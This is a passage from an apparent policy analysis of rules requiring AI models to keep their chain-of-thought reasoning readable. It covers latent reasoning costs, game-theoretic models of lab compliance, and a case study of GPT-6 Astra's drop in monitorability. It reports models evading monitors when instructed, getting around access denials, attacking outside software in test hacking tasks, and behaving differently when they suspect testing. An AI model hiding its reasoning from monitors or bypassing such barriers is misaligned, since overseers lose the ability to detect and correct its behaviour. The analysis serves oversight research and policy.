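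These results may soon be out of date, because researchers are still learning how to train looped models. One team changed only how it assigned rewards when training the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model, giving credit across all the loops instead of just the last. The model's MATH500 score rose from 71.6% to 86.0% with the same limit on written tokens.

### The HybridAgent claim

The most striking recent figures come from HybridAgent, which Zou and colleagues published in October 2026. It revives Coconut's idea with a small adapter that converts the hidden state into something closer to an ordinary word input. The model switches to silent thinking on its own and returns to text to use a tool or give an answer. To train it, the researchers marked as silent the steps in 54,000 written solutions that the model could easily predict, and kept tool use and important decisions in text.

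After reinforcement learning, the 14-billion-parameter version of HybridAgent scored 88.2% on MATH500, against 87.4% for the best text-only version of the same model, and did much better on a web-research test, at 49.5% against 40.5%. Before reinforcement learning, though, text was slightly ahead on two of the four tests at the smallest model size. Large models that reason in text also scored well above HybridAgent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, where it got 16.0% and Kimi-K3 got 31.4%.

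Zou and colleagues estimate computing savings of 2.7 times at 14 billion parameters and 3.7 times at 4 billion. These figures are not measured spending. They cover everything the agent generates, including tool calls and answers, but exclude reading the prompt, looking back over a long context and running the tools. The Taiwanese column *當思考鏈拒絕被閱讀 AI推理追蹤的審計危機與可控性焦慮* (張, 2026) incorrectly describes the estimates as savings on the thinking segment alone.

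The estimate also fits poorly with the paper's other results. It counts each silent step as a full pass through the model, the same as a written token, so nearly all the saving has to come from taking fewer steps. But the paper reports only 35.5% to 54.7% fewer steps, which would cut computation by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.2. The gap is widest for the smallest model, which took 35% fewer steps but supposedly used 3.7 times less computation. The step counts and the estimate may come from different sets of questions. The measured speed-up, 1.8 to 2.6 times, is also smaller than the claimed saving.

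If most of the saving comes from taking fewer steps, a lab might get much of it with terse text. Zou and colleagues tried replacing every silent step with the numbers for the nearest word in the vocabulary. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by only one point at 14 billion parameters and two points at 8 billion, so those words preserved most of the information the model was using. Preventing the larger model from thinking silently lowered its score by more than nine points. A model that wrote the same words down might need little more computation, although the researchers did not test one. Its terse notes would also have to meet the rule's standard for readability.

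### What it would do to a serving bill

Suppose a company pays $100 to serve a batch of requests, and $60 of that goes on thinking. The 60% share is an assumption, and real shares will vary with the work. If latent reasoning divided the cost of thinking by 2.7, the $60 would fall to about $22 and the whole bill to about $62, a saving of 38%. If it divided the cost by 3.7, thinking would cost about $16 and the whole bill would be about $56, a saving of 44%.

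For any other share, the calculation is:

saving = share of the bill affected × (1 − 1 ÷ cost reduction)

The table compares the claimed cost reduction with the smaller one implied by the paper's step counts.

| Share of the bill affected | Saving if costs fall 2.7 to 3.7 times | Saving if steps fall by 35.5% to 54.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19% to 22% | 11% to 16% |
| 60% | 38% to 44% | 21% to 33% |
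| 80% | 50% to 58% | 28% to 44% |
| 90% | 57% to 66% | 32% to 49% |

The HybridAgent estimate covers everything the model generates, so the share to use is larger than the share for thinking alone. If the company spends another $20 on writing answers and tool calls, the 80% row applies. But an agent that reads thousands of pages and writes a short report might belong in the 30% row, because latent reasoning doesn't reduce the cost of reading.

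A mandate that forbade latent reasoning would cost the company what it could have saved. Using the smaller estimate and a 60% share, that is $21 to $33 of every $100 the company now spends.

### Using a smaller model that thinks longer

Labs can face a monitorability tax without using latent reasoning. A larger model does more calculation for each word, so it can work out more before it writes anything. OpenAI examined this in its December 2025 study, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al.).

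To score monitorability, the researchers built 13 evaluations with a total of 24 test environments. In some, they changed the task, for instance by adding a hint, and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the hint had changed the model's behaviour. In others, they used problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires particular theorems, and the monitor had to identify which one the model had used. In the rest, the monitor had to predict something the researchers could check independently, such as whether a program cheated.

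The main score is G-mean². In its standard form, it multiplies the share of real cases a monitor flags by the share of innocent cases it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and correctly clears 80% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. The sample outcome rule has no limit on false alarms, and a legislator could use this score to add one.

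Most frontier reasoning models were fairly monitorable, and more so when they thought for longer. There were exceptions, including very low monitorability on Scruples, a test that checks whether the reasoning reveals that a model is trying to please the user.

To measure the tradeoff, the researchers trained a family of models, varying the computing used in initial training by a factor of a hundred. They gave every model the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming, then ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. This let them compare how easy equally capable models were to monitor. A smaller model that thought for longer could often match a larger one that thought briefly, and it was easier to monitor.

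In an invented example, a large model uses 10 units of computing per token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, for a total of 10,000 units. A small model uses 2 units per token but needs 8,000 tokens, for a total of 16,000. The lab uses 60% more computing for the same ability and gets a much longer text to read. With the same 16,000 units, the large model could have reasoned for 1,600 tokens, which might have made it slightly more capable. The tax is either the extra 6,000 units or the capability lost by not using all 16,000 on the large model.

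OpenAI describes the second version of the tax as "a small capability cost" in return for much better monitorability. That description leaves out the customer's waiting time, which could matter a great deal when a model writes eight times as much. The researchers also trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. They measured capability on the same kinds of problem the models had trained on, so the tax could be larger on unfamiliar work.

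A mandate could impose this tax without mentioning model size. If a large model failed an outcome rule, its developer might comply by offering a smaller model that reasons for longer. An architecture rule would be less likely to push developers toward smaller models, since making a model wider barely changes its opaque serial depth.

### Giving up ways of training

What a lab loses by giving up forbidden training methods is harder to measure, because it would have to train a model both ways to find out. It may lose something, since the agent that OpenAI penalised for "bad thoughts" improved for a while. A lab that obeys a ban on grading the CoT gives up that early improvement, but it also avoids the hidden cheating that followed.

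Penalties for long reasoning have a clearer commercial value. If they shorten reasoning by a fifth, which is again an assumption, the company that now spends $60 of its $100 bill on thinking would spend $75 without them, raising the bill to $115. A training rule would impose this cost if it covered the length of reasoning, but the sample clause covers only the content.

Labs would lose far more by giving up reinforcement learning itself than by giving up anything else, but the 2025 evidence did not suggest that they had to. OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its frontier training runs and found that it improved early on and then hardly changed. Two runs are a small sample, though, and nine months later Pachocki warned that monitoring was becoming less reliable, so a regulator shouldn't treat that result as permanent.

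### Paying for the monitors

Better monitoring takes more computing. When OpenAI tested different monitors on GPT-5 Thinking, then one of its leading models, larger monitors generally did better, and reasoning monitors improved when they thought for longer. In a separate test on o4-mini, a smaller model, extra thinking improved the monitor's results faster when the monitor could see the model's chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers. Readable reasoning therefore makes spending on monitoring more effective.

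The basic cost of having a monitor read an agent's reasoning is probably modest. The computation needed to process a token is roughly proportional to the size of the model, so a monitor a tenth of the agent's size needs about a tenth of the computation to read what the agent wrote. For the company that spends $60 on thinking, that would add about $6. It could add less, because chips can process existing text in parallel but have to write new text one token at a time. A monitor as large as the agent could cost ten times as much as the smaller one, and any reasoning of its own would add to that.

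A lab can save money by reserving expensive checks for suspicious cases. OpenAI tried asking models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had done "something sketchy". This made the models easier to monitor, especially when their original reasoning was short. Most of the benefit came from the new reasoning that the questions prompted, which revealed more than the models' direct answers. The results are preliminary, but a lab would pay for this check only when it wanted a closer look.

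Latent reasoning would also reduce the cost of monitoring, but only by giving the monitor less to read. On a set of mathematics problems, the largest HybridAgent wrote 284 tokens per problem, compared with 497 for the text-only model. Monitors that saw only the visible text could predict about as well as before, and sometimes better, whether the answer was right. But spotting a wrong answer in mathematics is very different from detecting a plan the model is trying to hide, so this doesn't show that latent reasoning is safe to leave unread.

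### From small models to the frontier

OpenAI's results on monitors and reinforcement learning come from models that were at or near the frontier in 2025. They show how well monitoring worked but not how much it cost the company. OpenAI measured the tax on a family of models trained for the experiment, so applying that measurement to a current flagship model means extrapolating.

The savings from latent reasoning were measured on much smaller models. Coconut's original results are for GPT-2, Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters, and the largest HybridAgent has 14 billion. The $21 to $33 in the example is therefore extrapolated from small models and based on an assumed bill. The cost of giving up training methods is the least certain, since the main evidence is one experiment on programming tasks deliberately made easy to cheat on.

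Even within HybridAgent, the trends conflict on whether latent reasoning would be worth more or less in a frontier model. As the model grows from 4 to 14 billion parameters, the estimated cost saving shrinks from 3.7 to 2.7 times, but the reduction in steps grows from about 35% to 54%.

The best sign that the savings hold in frontier models is that OpenAI reportedly used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. 張 writes that it did so to improve performance and reduce costs. OpenAI probably wouldn't have used the design in its flagship if it expected to be worse off, but we can't tell from this how much it gained.

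## Checking whether a lab gains by dropping it alone

If latent reasoning saved a frontier lab $21 to $33 of every $100 it spends on serving its models, the lab would have an obvious reason to stop keeping their reasoning readable. But if its rivals found out and switched too, the lab would lose its lead, and every lab would have models that are harder to monitor. A simple repeated game shows whether the temporary gain is larger than the lasting loss.

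### A game with a delay

Suppose each period lasts six months, the reporting interval Redwood Research wants for labs. All labs comply at first, then one drops readable reasoning. It gains g per period until someone detects the change T periods later, when all the other labs drop readable reasoning too. From then on, the first lab is worse off by c per period than if everyone had kept complying. It also receives a single penalty, F. The discount factor, d, is how much the lab values something one period away compared with having it now.

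The lab does better by complying when:

g(1 − dᵀ)/(1 − d) ≤ dᵀ(F + c/(1 − d))

The left side is the sum of the gains before detection. The right side is the penalty plus all later losses, multiplied by dᵀ because they start T periods away.

g would include the computing the lab saves and the customers it wins, minus whatever it loses by understanding its own models less well. c is a loss even though every lab would then have the cheaper design, because competition would probably force labs to pass much of the saving on to customers, while they would still have weaker monitoring and more incidents to deal with. F is zero, apart from any embarrassment, for a voluntary promise like the Frontier Model Forum's recommendations.

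Suppose d = 0.9, g = 10, c = 4 and F = 0. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured any of them for a real lab. If detection takes four periods, the lab gains 10 + 9 + 8.1 + 7.3 = 34.4. The later losses would be worth 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 if they began at once, but because they begin four periods later, they are worth 26.2 today. The lab therefore drops readable reasoning. A penalty of 15, discounted in the same way, raises the losses to 36.1, which is more than the gain, so the lab complies.

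| Periods until detection | Gain before detection | Later loss, no penalty | Smallest penalty that works if rivals then drop it too | Smallest penalty that works if rivals keep complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 36.0 | None | 11.1 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 32.4 | None | 23.5 |
| 3 | 27.1 | 29.2 | None | 37.2 |
| 4 | 34.4 | 26.2 | 12.4 | 52.4 |
| 6 | 46.9 | 21.3 | 48.2 | 88.2 |

The last column matters most to a legislator. In the basic game, labs comply mainly because they fear a general collapse of compliance. A law is meant to prevent that collapse by making the offender return to readable reasoning while everyone else keeps complying. The offender then never suffers the loss of 4 per period, so the penalty has to outweigh the whole gain from dropping readable reasoning. With detection after four periods, this raises the minimum penalty from 12.4 to 52.4.

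Without a penalty, the condition simplifies to dᵀ ≥ g/(g + c). In the example, g/(g + c) is 0.714. A delay of three periods gives 0.9³ = 0.729, which narrowly meets the condition, but a delay of four gives 0.656, which is too low. If better engineering of readable models halved the gain from dropping them, from 10 to 5, the threshold would fall to 0.556 and the condition would hold for delays of up to five periods. Research that reduces this gain can therefore partly substitute for faster inspection.

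The game assumes that the other labs follow once one lab moves. Several safety experts expected this when they learned of GPT-6 Astra's looped design, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026). They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

It also assumes that the first lab's advantage ends at detection, which is probably too optimistic. A lab that has spent 18 months learning to train latent reasoners would still be ahead of rivals that were just starting. If that head start were worth 2 per period indefinitely, the lab's loss after detection would fall from 4 to 2, and compliance would hold only if detection took a single period.

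*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this lasting lead in a more elaborate model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and if they get too far ahead of safety research, they risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each sees the other's progress only after a delay, when the other deploys its model. A firm that secretly speeds up keeps the lead it has built, even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out. When the risk is neither very low nor very high, the firms can sustain restraint only if the delay is below a certain cutoff. The model is about the speed of development, not readability, but the delay has the same effect as T. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by placing outside evaluators, such as METR's, inside the companies.

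Detection also won't deter a lab that expects the race to end before it can be punished. Suppose the lab in the example believes that each period has a one-in-four chance of settling the race, after which its past conduct won't matter. Its discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.675. By dropping readable reasoning, it then gains 10 and loses only 8.3, even if its rivals find out after one period. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model of a nearly winner-takes-all race, where verification slows the development phase but makes the endgame less stable. This is a serious problem for a mandate, because Pachocki and others at the leading labs expect AI to be driving much of its own development within a few years.

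### When trust is enough

The sign of g determines what kind of problem the rule has to solve. This table shows what a lab gets in one period, depending on its own choice and its rivals'. It adds another illustrative number, a loss of 10 for a lab that keeps complying after its rivals have stopped.

| The lab's choice | Rivals comply | Rivals drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | −10 |
| Drop it, if dropping it alone pays | 10 | −4 |
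| Drop it, if dropping it alone doesn't pay | −2 | −4 |

The first two rows form a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab is better off dropping readable reasoning whatever its rivals do, but when they all drop it, each ends up at −4 instead of 0. Promises don't help, because each lab would want to break its promise even if it were certain the others would keep theirs.

If the third row replaces the second, the labs are in an assurance game. Each lab prefers to comply if the others do, and drops readable reasoning only because it fears that the others will drop it. With these payoffs, a lab complies if it is at least 75% sure that its rivals will. At exactly 75%, it expects to lose 2.5 whether or not it complies.

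The more rivals a lab has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will comply, and a single defector may be enough to start a collapse in compliance. If a lab gives each rival a 90% chance of complying, independently of the others, it can be 81% sure that two rivals will both comply but only 73% sure that three will. If the confidence it needs before complying lies between those two figures, it would comply in an industry of three labs but not in one of four.

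Fast detection can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game. In the original example, a lab always gains over a single period by dropping readable reasoning. But if detection takes three periods, a lab that drops it alone gains 27.1 and later loses 29.2, so it prefers to comply as long as it expects the others to. The bad outcome is still possible, since Fudenberg and Koh find that if both firms expect a race, they will race, however short the detection delay.

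Economists and political theorists disagree about which game describes AI, largely because they make different assumptions about what the players want. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two rival powers as a prisoner's dilemma. Each power's score is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The score doesn't fall when AI goes wrong, so slowing down for safety can only lower it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes the opposing argument, by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. They think racing increases the risks of war and of losing control of AI so much that a rational state would prefer mutual restraint.

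Fudenberg and Koh's model contains both cases. They measure the danger of racing as an effective hazard, h, the constant rate of disaster that would make a race worth as much to the firms as the changing risk they really face. If α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, β how strongly its rival's progress lowers them, and v the speed of safety research as a fraction of top development speed, then racing and restraint are both stable when:

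(1 − v)(α − β) ≤ h ≤ (1 − v)α

Below that range, the firms can't sustain permanent restraint. Above it, restraint is stable and always racing is not. With α = 2, β = 1 and v = 0.5, the range runs from 0.5 to 1. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it keeps racing too. The loss from slowing down is only about 1.5%, but that is enough to deter the firm. The range is (1 − v)β wide, so trust matters over a wider range of risks when firms are more exposed to each other's progress.

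In a third case, the labs don't want a rule at all. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two safe players get 1 each per round and two unsafe players get 2 each. Without any lasting risk, both players do better if both are unsafe, so neither gains from an agreement. Over a whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players expect 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better for them only if the risk of disaster is above about 13%. The third case corresponds to a negative c in the repeated game. If labs could keep most of the savings from latent reasoning and suffered little from weaker monitoring, only the penalty would deter them.

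Some company leaders talk as if they were in an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements are easy to make, and these were about pausing development, which is much more drastic than keeping reasoning readable. Still, we would expect them from leaders who would comply if they could trust the others to do the same.

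*Racing to Ruin* also examines what happens when each firm suspects that its rival may never stop. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster. If trust is intermediate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. If trust is high, two firms willing to stop will very probably do so.

Faster detection doesn't always help in that model. It reduces what a firm loses by waiting for its rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. At intermediate levels of trust, a moderate improvement in monitoring can therefore destroy an agreement that a larger improvement would restore. A readable-reasoning mandate could face this problem if several labs had already adopted latent designs and had to give them up, since each would want to see the others' new models first. A single legal deadline for all of them would remove much of the reason to wait.

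### How many rivals, and what they know

A lab's willingness to take risks also depends on how close it thinks the race is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

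Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e, where e is enmity. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the cut makes those wins slightly more dangerous. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). More rivals and more enmity reduce safety, while a larger μ increases it, because skill then matters more than cutting safety.

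For a lab deciding whether to keep reasoning readable, μ is large if latent reasoning offers only a small advantage relative to the differences in skill between labs. This table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 2, calculated with the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
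| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five greatly increases the danger in every pair of columns, and halving the enmity reduces it. Surprisingly, the danger also rises when teams know more about where they stand. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that can see a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

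There are exceptions. Extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With the importance of skill (μ) at 6 and enmity (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Public information can also be safer than private when skill matters little and enmity is low. For two teams with μ and e both at 0.5, the risk is 67% when everyone's skill is public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

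This result differs from the repeated game, in which labs behave better when they find out sooner what the others are doing. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once, and the race ends when someone wins. They can't use information to respond to a rival that cuts corners, as labs can in the repeated game, so it only helps them judge how much risk to take. Armstrong and colleagues also consider what teams know about each other's skill, whereas T is the time it takes to learn whether a lab has broken the rule.

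A disclosure rule should therefore reveal as much as possible about compliance while giving away little about the strength of a lab's unreleased models. Opaque serial depth suits this fairly well, particularly if labs report it as a multiple of an open model's depth. Redwood Research also suggests comparing how a new method changes a model's ability without written reasoning with how it changes the model's overall ability. An outside evaluator could report whether ability without written reasoning had grown disproportionately, without publishing either score.

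### Whether labs would protect it for their own sake

All these models leave open how much a lab would lose by weakening its own monitoring. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, thinks the loss will be large. Carroll expects monitorability and control to become a major bottleneck for responsible AI development quite soon, because the same amount of leftover misbehaviour becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. Pachocki similarly expects AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". If they are right, a lab that can't monitor its models won't risk using them for its most valuable work, so labs will have a commercial reason to keep reasoning readable.

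Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is more pessimistic. He agrees that readable reasoning is valuable to the lab, but points out that it is also a public good. Since a lab doesn't count the benefit to everyone else, it will by default sacrifice too much of it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* formalizes this argument with two competing firms. Each counts its own loss from a global disaster but ignores its rival's equal loss, so it deploys too early.

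The two views fit into the repeated game if g is split into a benefit and a loss. Suppose latent reasoning is worth 18 per period to a lab in lower costs and extra sales, but weaker monitoring harms the lab by 8 and everyone else by 30. Then g = 18 − 8 = 10, as in the original example. The lab will drop readable reasoning, although the total harm of 38 is more than twice the benefit.

If Carroll's bottleneck raises the lab's own loss from 8 to 20, g becomes −2. The lab is then in the assurance game and will comply if it trusts its rivals to do the same. But Mowshowitz's point still holds, because the lab's restraint depends on the size of the saving. If a better latent design raised the saving from 18 to 25, the lab would switch, even though the total harm would be 50.

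Whether a lab gains by dropping readable reasoning on its own depends on whether its loss is larger than the saving and whether the loss arrives soon enough. Setting rivals aside, suppose the loss of 20 per period begins only after four periods, when the lab has its first serious incident. Until then the lab gains 18 per period, worth 61.9 in total after discounting. Afterwards it loses 2 per period, which totals only 13.1 after discounting, even if the lab can never switch back. A lab that fully understood this would therefore still drop readable reasoning.

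The Hugging Face incident offers some support for each side. The training delays hurt OpenAI badly, but they came only after the bad habits had grown unnoticed, and much of the harm fell on other companies. Ordinary customers can't put much pressure on a lab either, since they never see the reasoning and would find it hard to reward the lab for keeping it readable.

Carroll's prediction also applies only to responsible developers. A lab that doesn't look for misbehaviour may not feel held back by being unable to find it. Mowshowitz expects the bottleneck to constrain irresponsible developers quickly too, because nobody will want to use an unreliable system. But he sees a risk that this won't happen quickly enough. In an assurance game, one irresponsible lab may be enough to make the others give up readable reasoning.

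Carroll doesn't conclude that self-interest will solve the problem. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Carroll said it was in "everyone's interest to agree on shared bounds for monitorability". In a later statement quoted in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Carroll called voluntary slowdowns "great" but said it was hard to rely on every company to make them.

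A drafter should therefore set the penalty and inspection schedule for the lab with the most to gain from breaking the rule, not a typical one. Making labs pay for the harm their models do to others would also help. In the example, full liability would move the outside cost of 30 onto the lab and change g from 10 to −20. But a lab that expects to pay only after an incident several years away will discount that cost too, so liability can't replace early detection.

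## GPT-6 Astra as a test of voluntary restraint

OpenAI faced this kind of choice in September 2026. It had a more efficient design ready to release, and no law required it to keep its models' reasoning readable. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed the 2025 appeal to preserve chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring, and the company had just used readable reasoning to work out what its agents did to Hugging Face.

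### From the leak to the release

The public learned about the design from a leak. In early September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra used a technique that improved its performance but made less of its thinking visible. The technique was recurrent depth. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI promised "additional chain-of-thought monitoring" for the model in a blog post the same day.

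Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...* that safety researchers reacted with alarm. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company appeared to be crossing "one of the few redlines" the industry has. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the move "potentially reckless" and noted that investigators had relied on the agents' chains of thought to reconstruct the July attack.

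Pachocki replied within hours, on September 2. He wrote on X that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's flagship from 2023. He and several colleagues criticised The Information for causing undue alarm, and said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Some of the alarmed researchers then softened their views. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of advanced AI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, and said it would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will.

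Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". In an assurance game, a mistaken belief about one lab could be enough to start such a race. Only OpenAI could correct the mistake, since it keeps the designs of both GPT-4 and Astra secret.

The figure is reassuring if it is accurate. With GPT-4 as the reference model, Astra would satisfy the sample architecture rule, which allows twice the reference depth. But Pachocki's post didn't include a counting method, and an inspector would need both models' designs to check the ratio.

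OpenAI released Astra the next day. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that only businesses had access at first, so that they could fix security weaknesses. OpenAI restricted access because of Astra's hacking skills, not its less readable reasoning.

OpenAI published its test results on the same day. Its *Safety overview* (2026) prominently lists the fall in monitorability as one of seven main points. But the public learned of it too late to influence the release.

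### What the tests found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in CoT monitorability compared with earlier models. The clearest change was in CoT controllability, or how well a model can shape its own reasoning text when instructed to. Testers gave the model a benchmark question and an instruction about its reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain keywords. A low score is better for safety, because a model that can't follow such instructions probably can't keep incriminating remarks out of its reasoning either.

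Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared texts of similar length. The table gives OpenAI's results for Astra, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. It also includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra separately.

| Measure | Test conditions | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT controllability, OpenAI | Question-answering tasks, reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 60.9% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
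| CoT controllability, UK institute | The institute's own test | 93% | 48% | – |
| No-CoT time horizon, UK institute | Competition mathematics, 50% success rate | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes | – |

In one example, Astra followed an instruction to alternate capital and lowercase letters throughout a physics calculation and still got the right answer. On the same question, GPT-5.5 Thinking used much of its reasoning to consider whether to follow the instruction, and then broke it.

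The bottom row shows each model's horizon, the difficulty at which it solves half of the problems without writing any reasoning. The institute measures difficulty in time. Astra's horizon is almost nine times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's, or about three doublings. At the rates Redwood Research had estimated from earlier models, that would be two to three years of progress in a single step.

The institute warns that this estimate may be too high because Astra may have seen some of the problems during training. Redwood also used different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But OpenAI's own testers found that Astra could do far more without written reasoning than earlier models, including tasks that required an immediate numerical answer. The increase is therefore much more certain than its size. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying on release day that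 Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". OpenAI says it has no current plans to offer customers a version of Astra with its reasoning switched off.

OpenAI also repeated its 2025 monitorability tests, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. When the monitor saw only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most reasoning lengths. It also generally did worse when it saw everything the model produced, but better when it saw only the actions. Most of the fall in chain-of-thought monitorability came from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none. The gap mostly closed when the reasoning was longer.

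OpenAI could therefore recover some, but not all, of the lost monitorability by making Astra think for longer, which is another example of the monitorability tax. On one set of health questions, testers changed the prompt in a way that shifted Astra's answers, but even its longer reasoning justified those answers as if the change had not influenced them.

When testers told Astra to evade its monitors, it succeeded more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially against monitors that saw only its reasoning. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could disguise the reasoning it needed to complete a hard task.

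The UK institute had little time and didn't test whether Astra could evade monitors in practice. It found the raw reasoning compressed but generally understandable, with more phrases of unclear meaning than before. Customers receive summaries instead of the raw text, and on long simulated hacking tasks up to 80% of the summaries were missing. An outside overseer who depends on the summaries could therefore lose access to the reasoning even if the raw text stayed readable.

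### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI attributes the change to a more capable model. It is "fairly confident" that it did not put significant direct pressure on the CoT by grading it, and "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain the rise in controllability. It found that controllability rises with no-CoT capability. Tomek Korbak, a lead author of the 2025 appeal who was then investigating the cause at OpenAI, went further on X, attributing the whole fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence.

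Critics accept that capability explains part of the fall but think the fall is too large for capability to be the only cause. Based on Astra's general ability, one critic expected a no-CoT horizon of five to nine minutes, not 31. Critics also point out that controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with OpenAI's earlier models. Starting with a more capable model would not obviously reverse the effect of reinforcement learning.

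The critics suspect several causes. The loops, even if there are only a few, let Astra do more before it writes. OpenAI may have graded some reasoning by accident, as Anthropic did, or put indirect pressure on it by grading messages that Astra writes in a similar style. Astra's training data may also have included many accounts of labs reading their models' thoughts.

The correlation OpenAI found between controllability and no-CoT capability doesn't rule out the architecture as a partial cause of Astra's controllability. Suppose the loops made Astra better at solving problems without text, and that ability then made its text easier to control. Controllability and no-CoT capability would rise together, but the loops would still be partly responsible. OpenAI's statement about architecture in the system card also covers only controllability, not how much the loops added to no-CoT capability.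 A published comparison of two models that differed only in their loops would be much better evidence, and another comparison could test the effect of the new training.

For someone drafting a mandate, OpenAI's explanation is more worrying than the critics'. If OpenAI is right, Astra could pass both the sample architecture rule and the sample training rule and still be much harder to monitor than its predecessor. A disclosure rule would reveal the problem, but only an outcome rule could stop such a model. If the critics are right, OpenAI may be able to find the mistake and undo it in the next model.

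### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI argued that it could release a less monitorable model because the model behaved better. It had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each take the next step in 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the models received a warning or were denied access while working on a task. Astra tried to get around the warning or denial 19% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

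The first result is partly circular, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the coding tasks by judging the model's CoT, and Astra's CoT had become less informative. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The second result is stronger in this respect, since a tester can see from the model's actions whether it got around a barrier.

Astra may have behaved well partly because it suspected it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

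The UK institute still found bad behaviour in simulated hacking challenges. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the setting might be fake, so it is unclear whether it would attack real targets.

OpenAI also extended its misbehaviour monitoring to every customer session in which Astra uses tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) puts the compute cost of OpenAI's monitoring at 20%. This is real restraint, but a rival that skipped the monitoring would save that money, and customers might not notice.

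### What rivals disclosed and what came next

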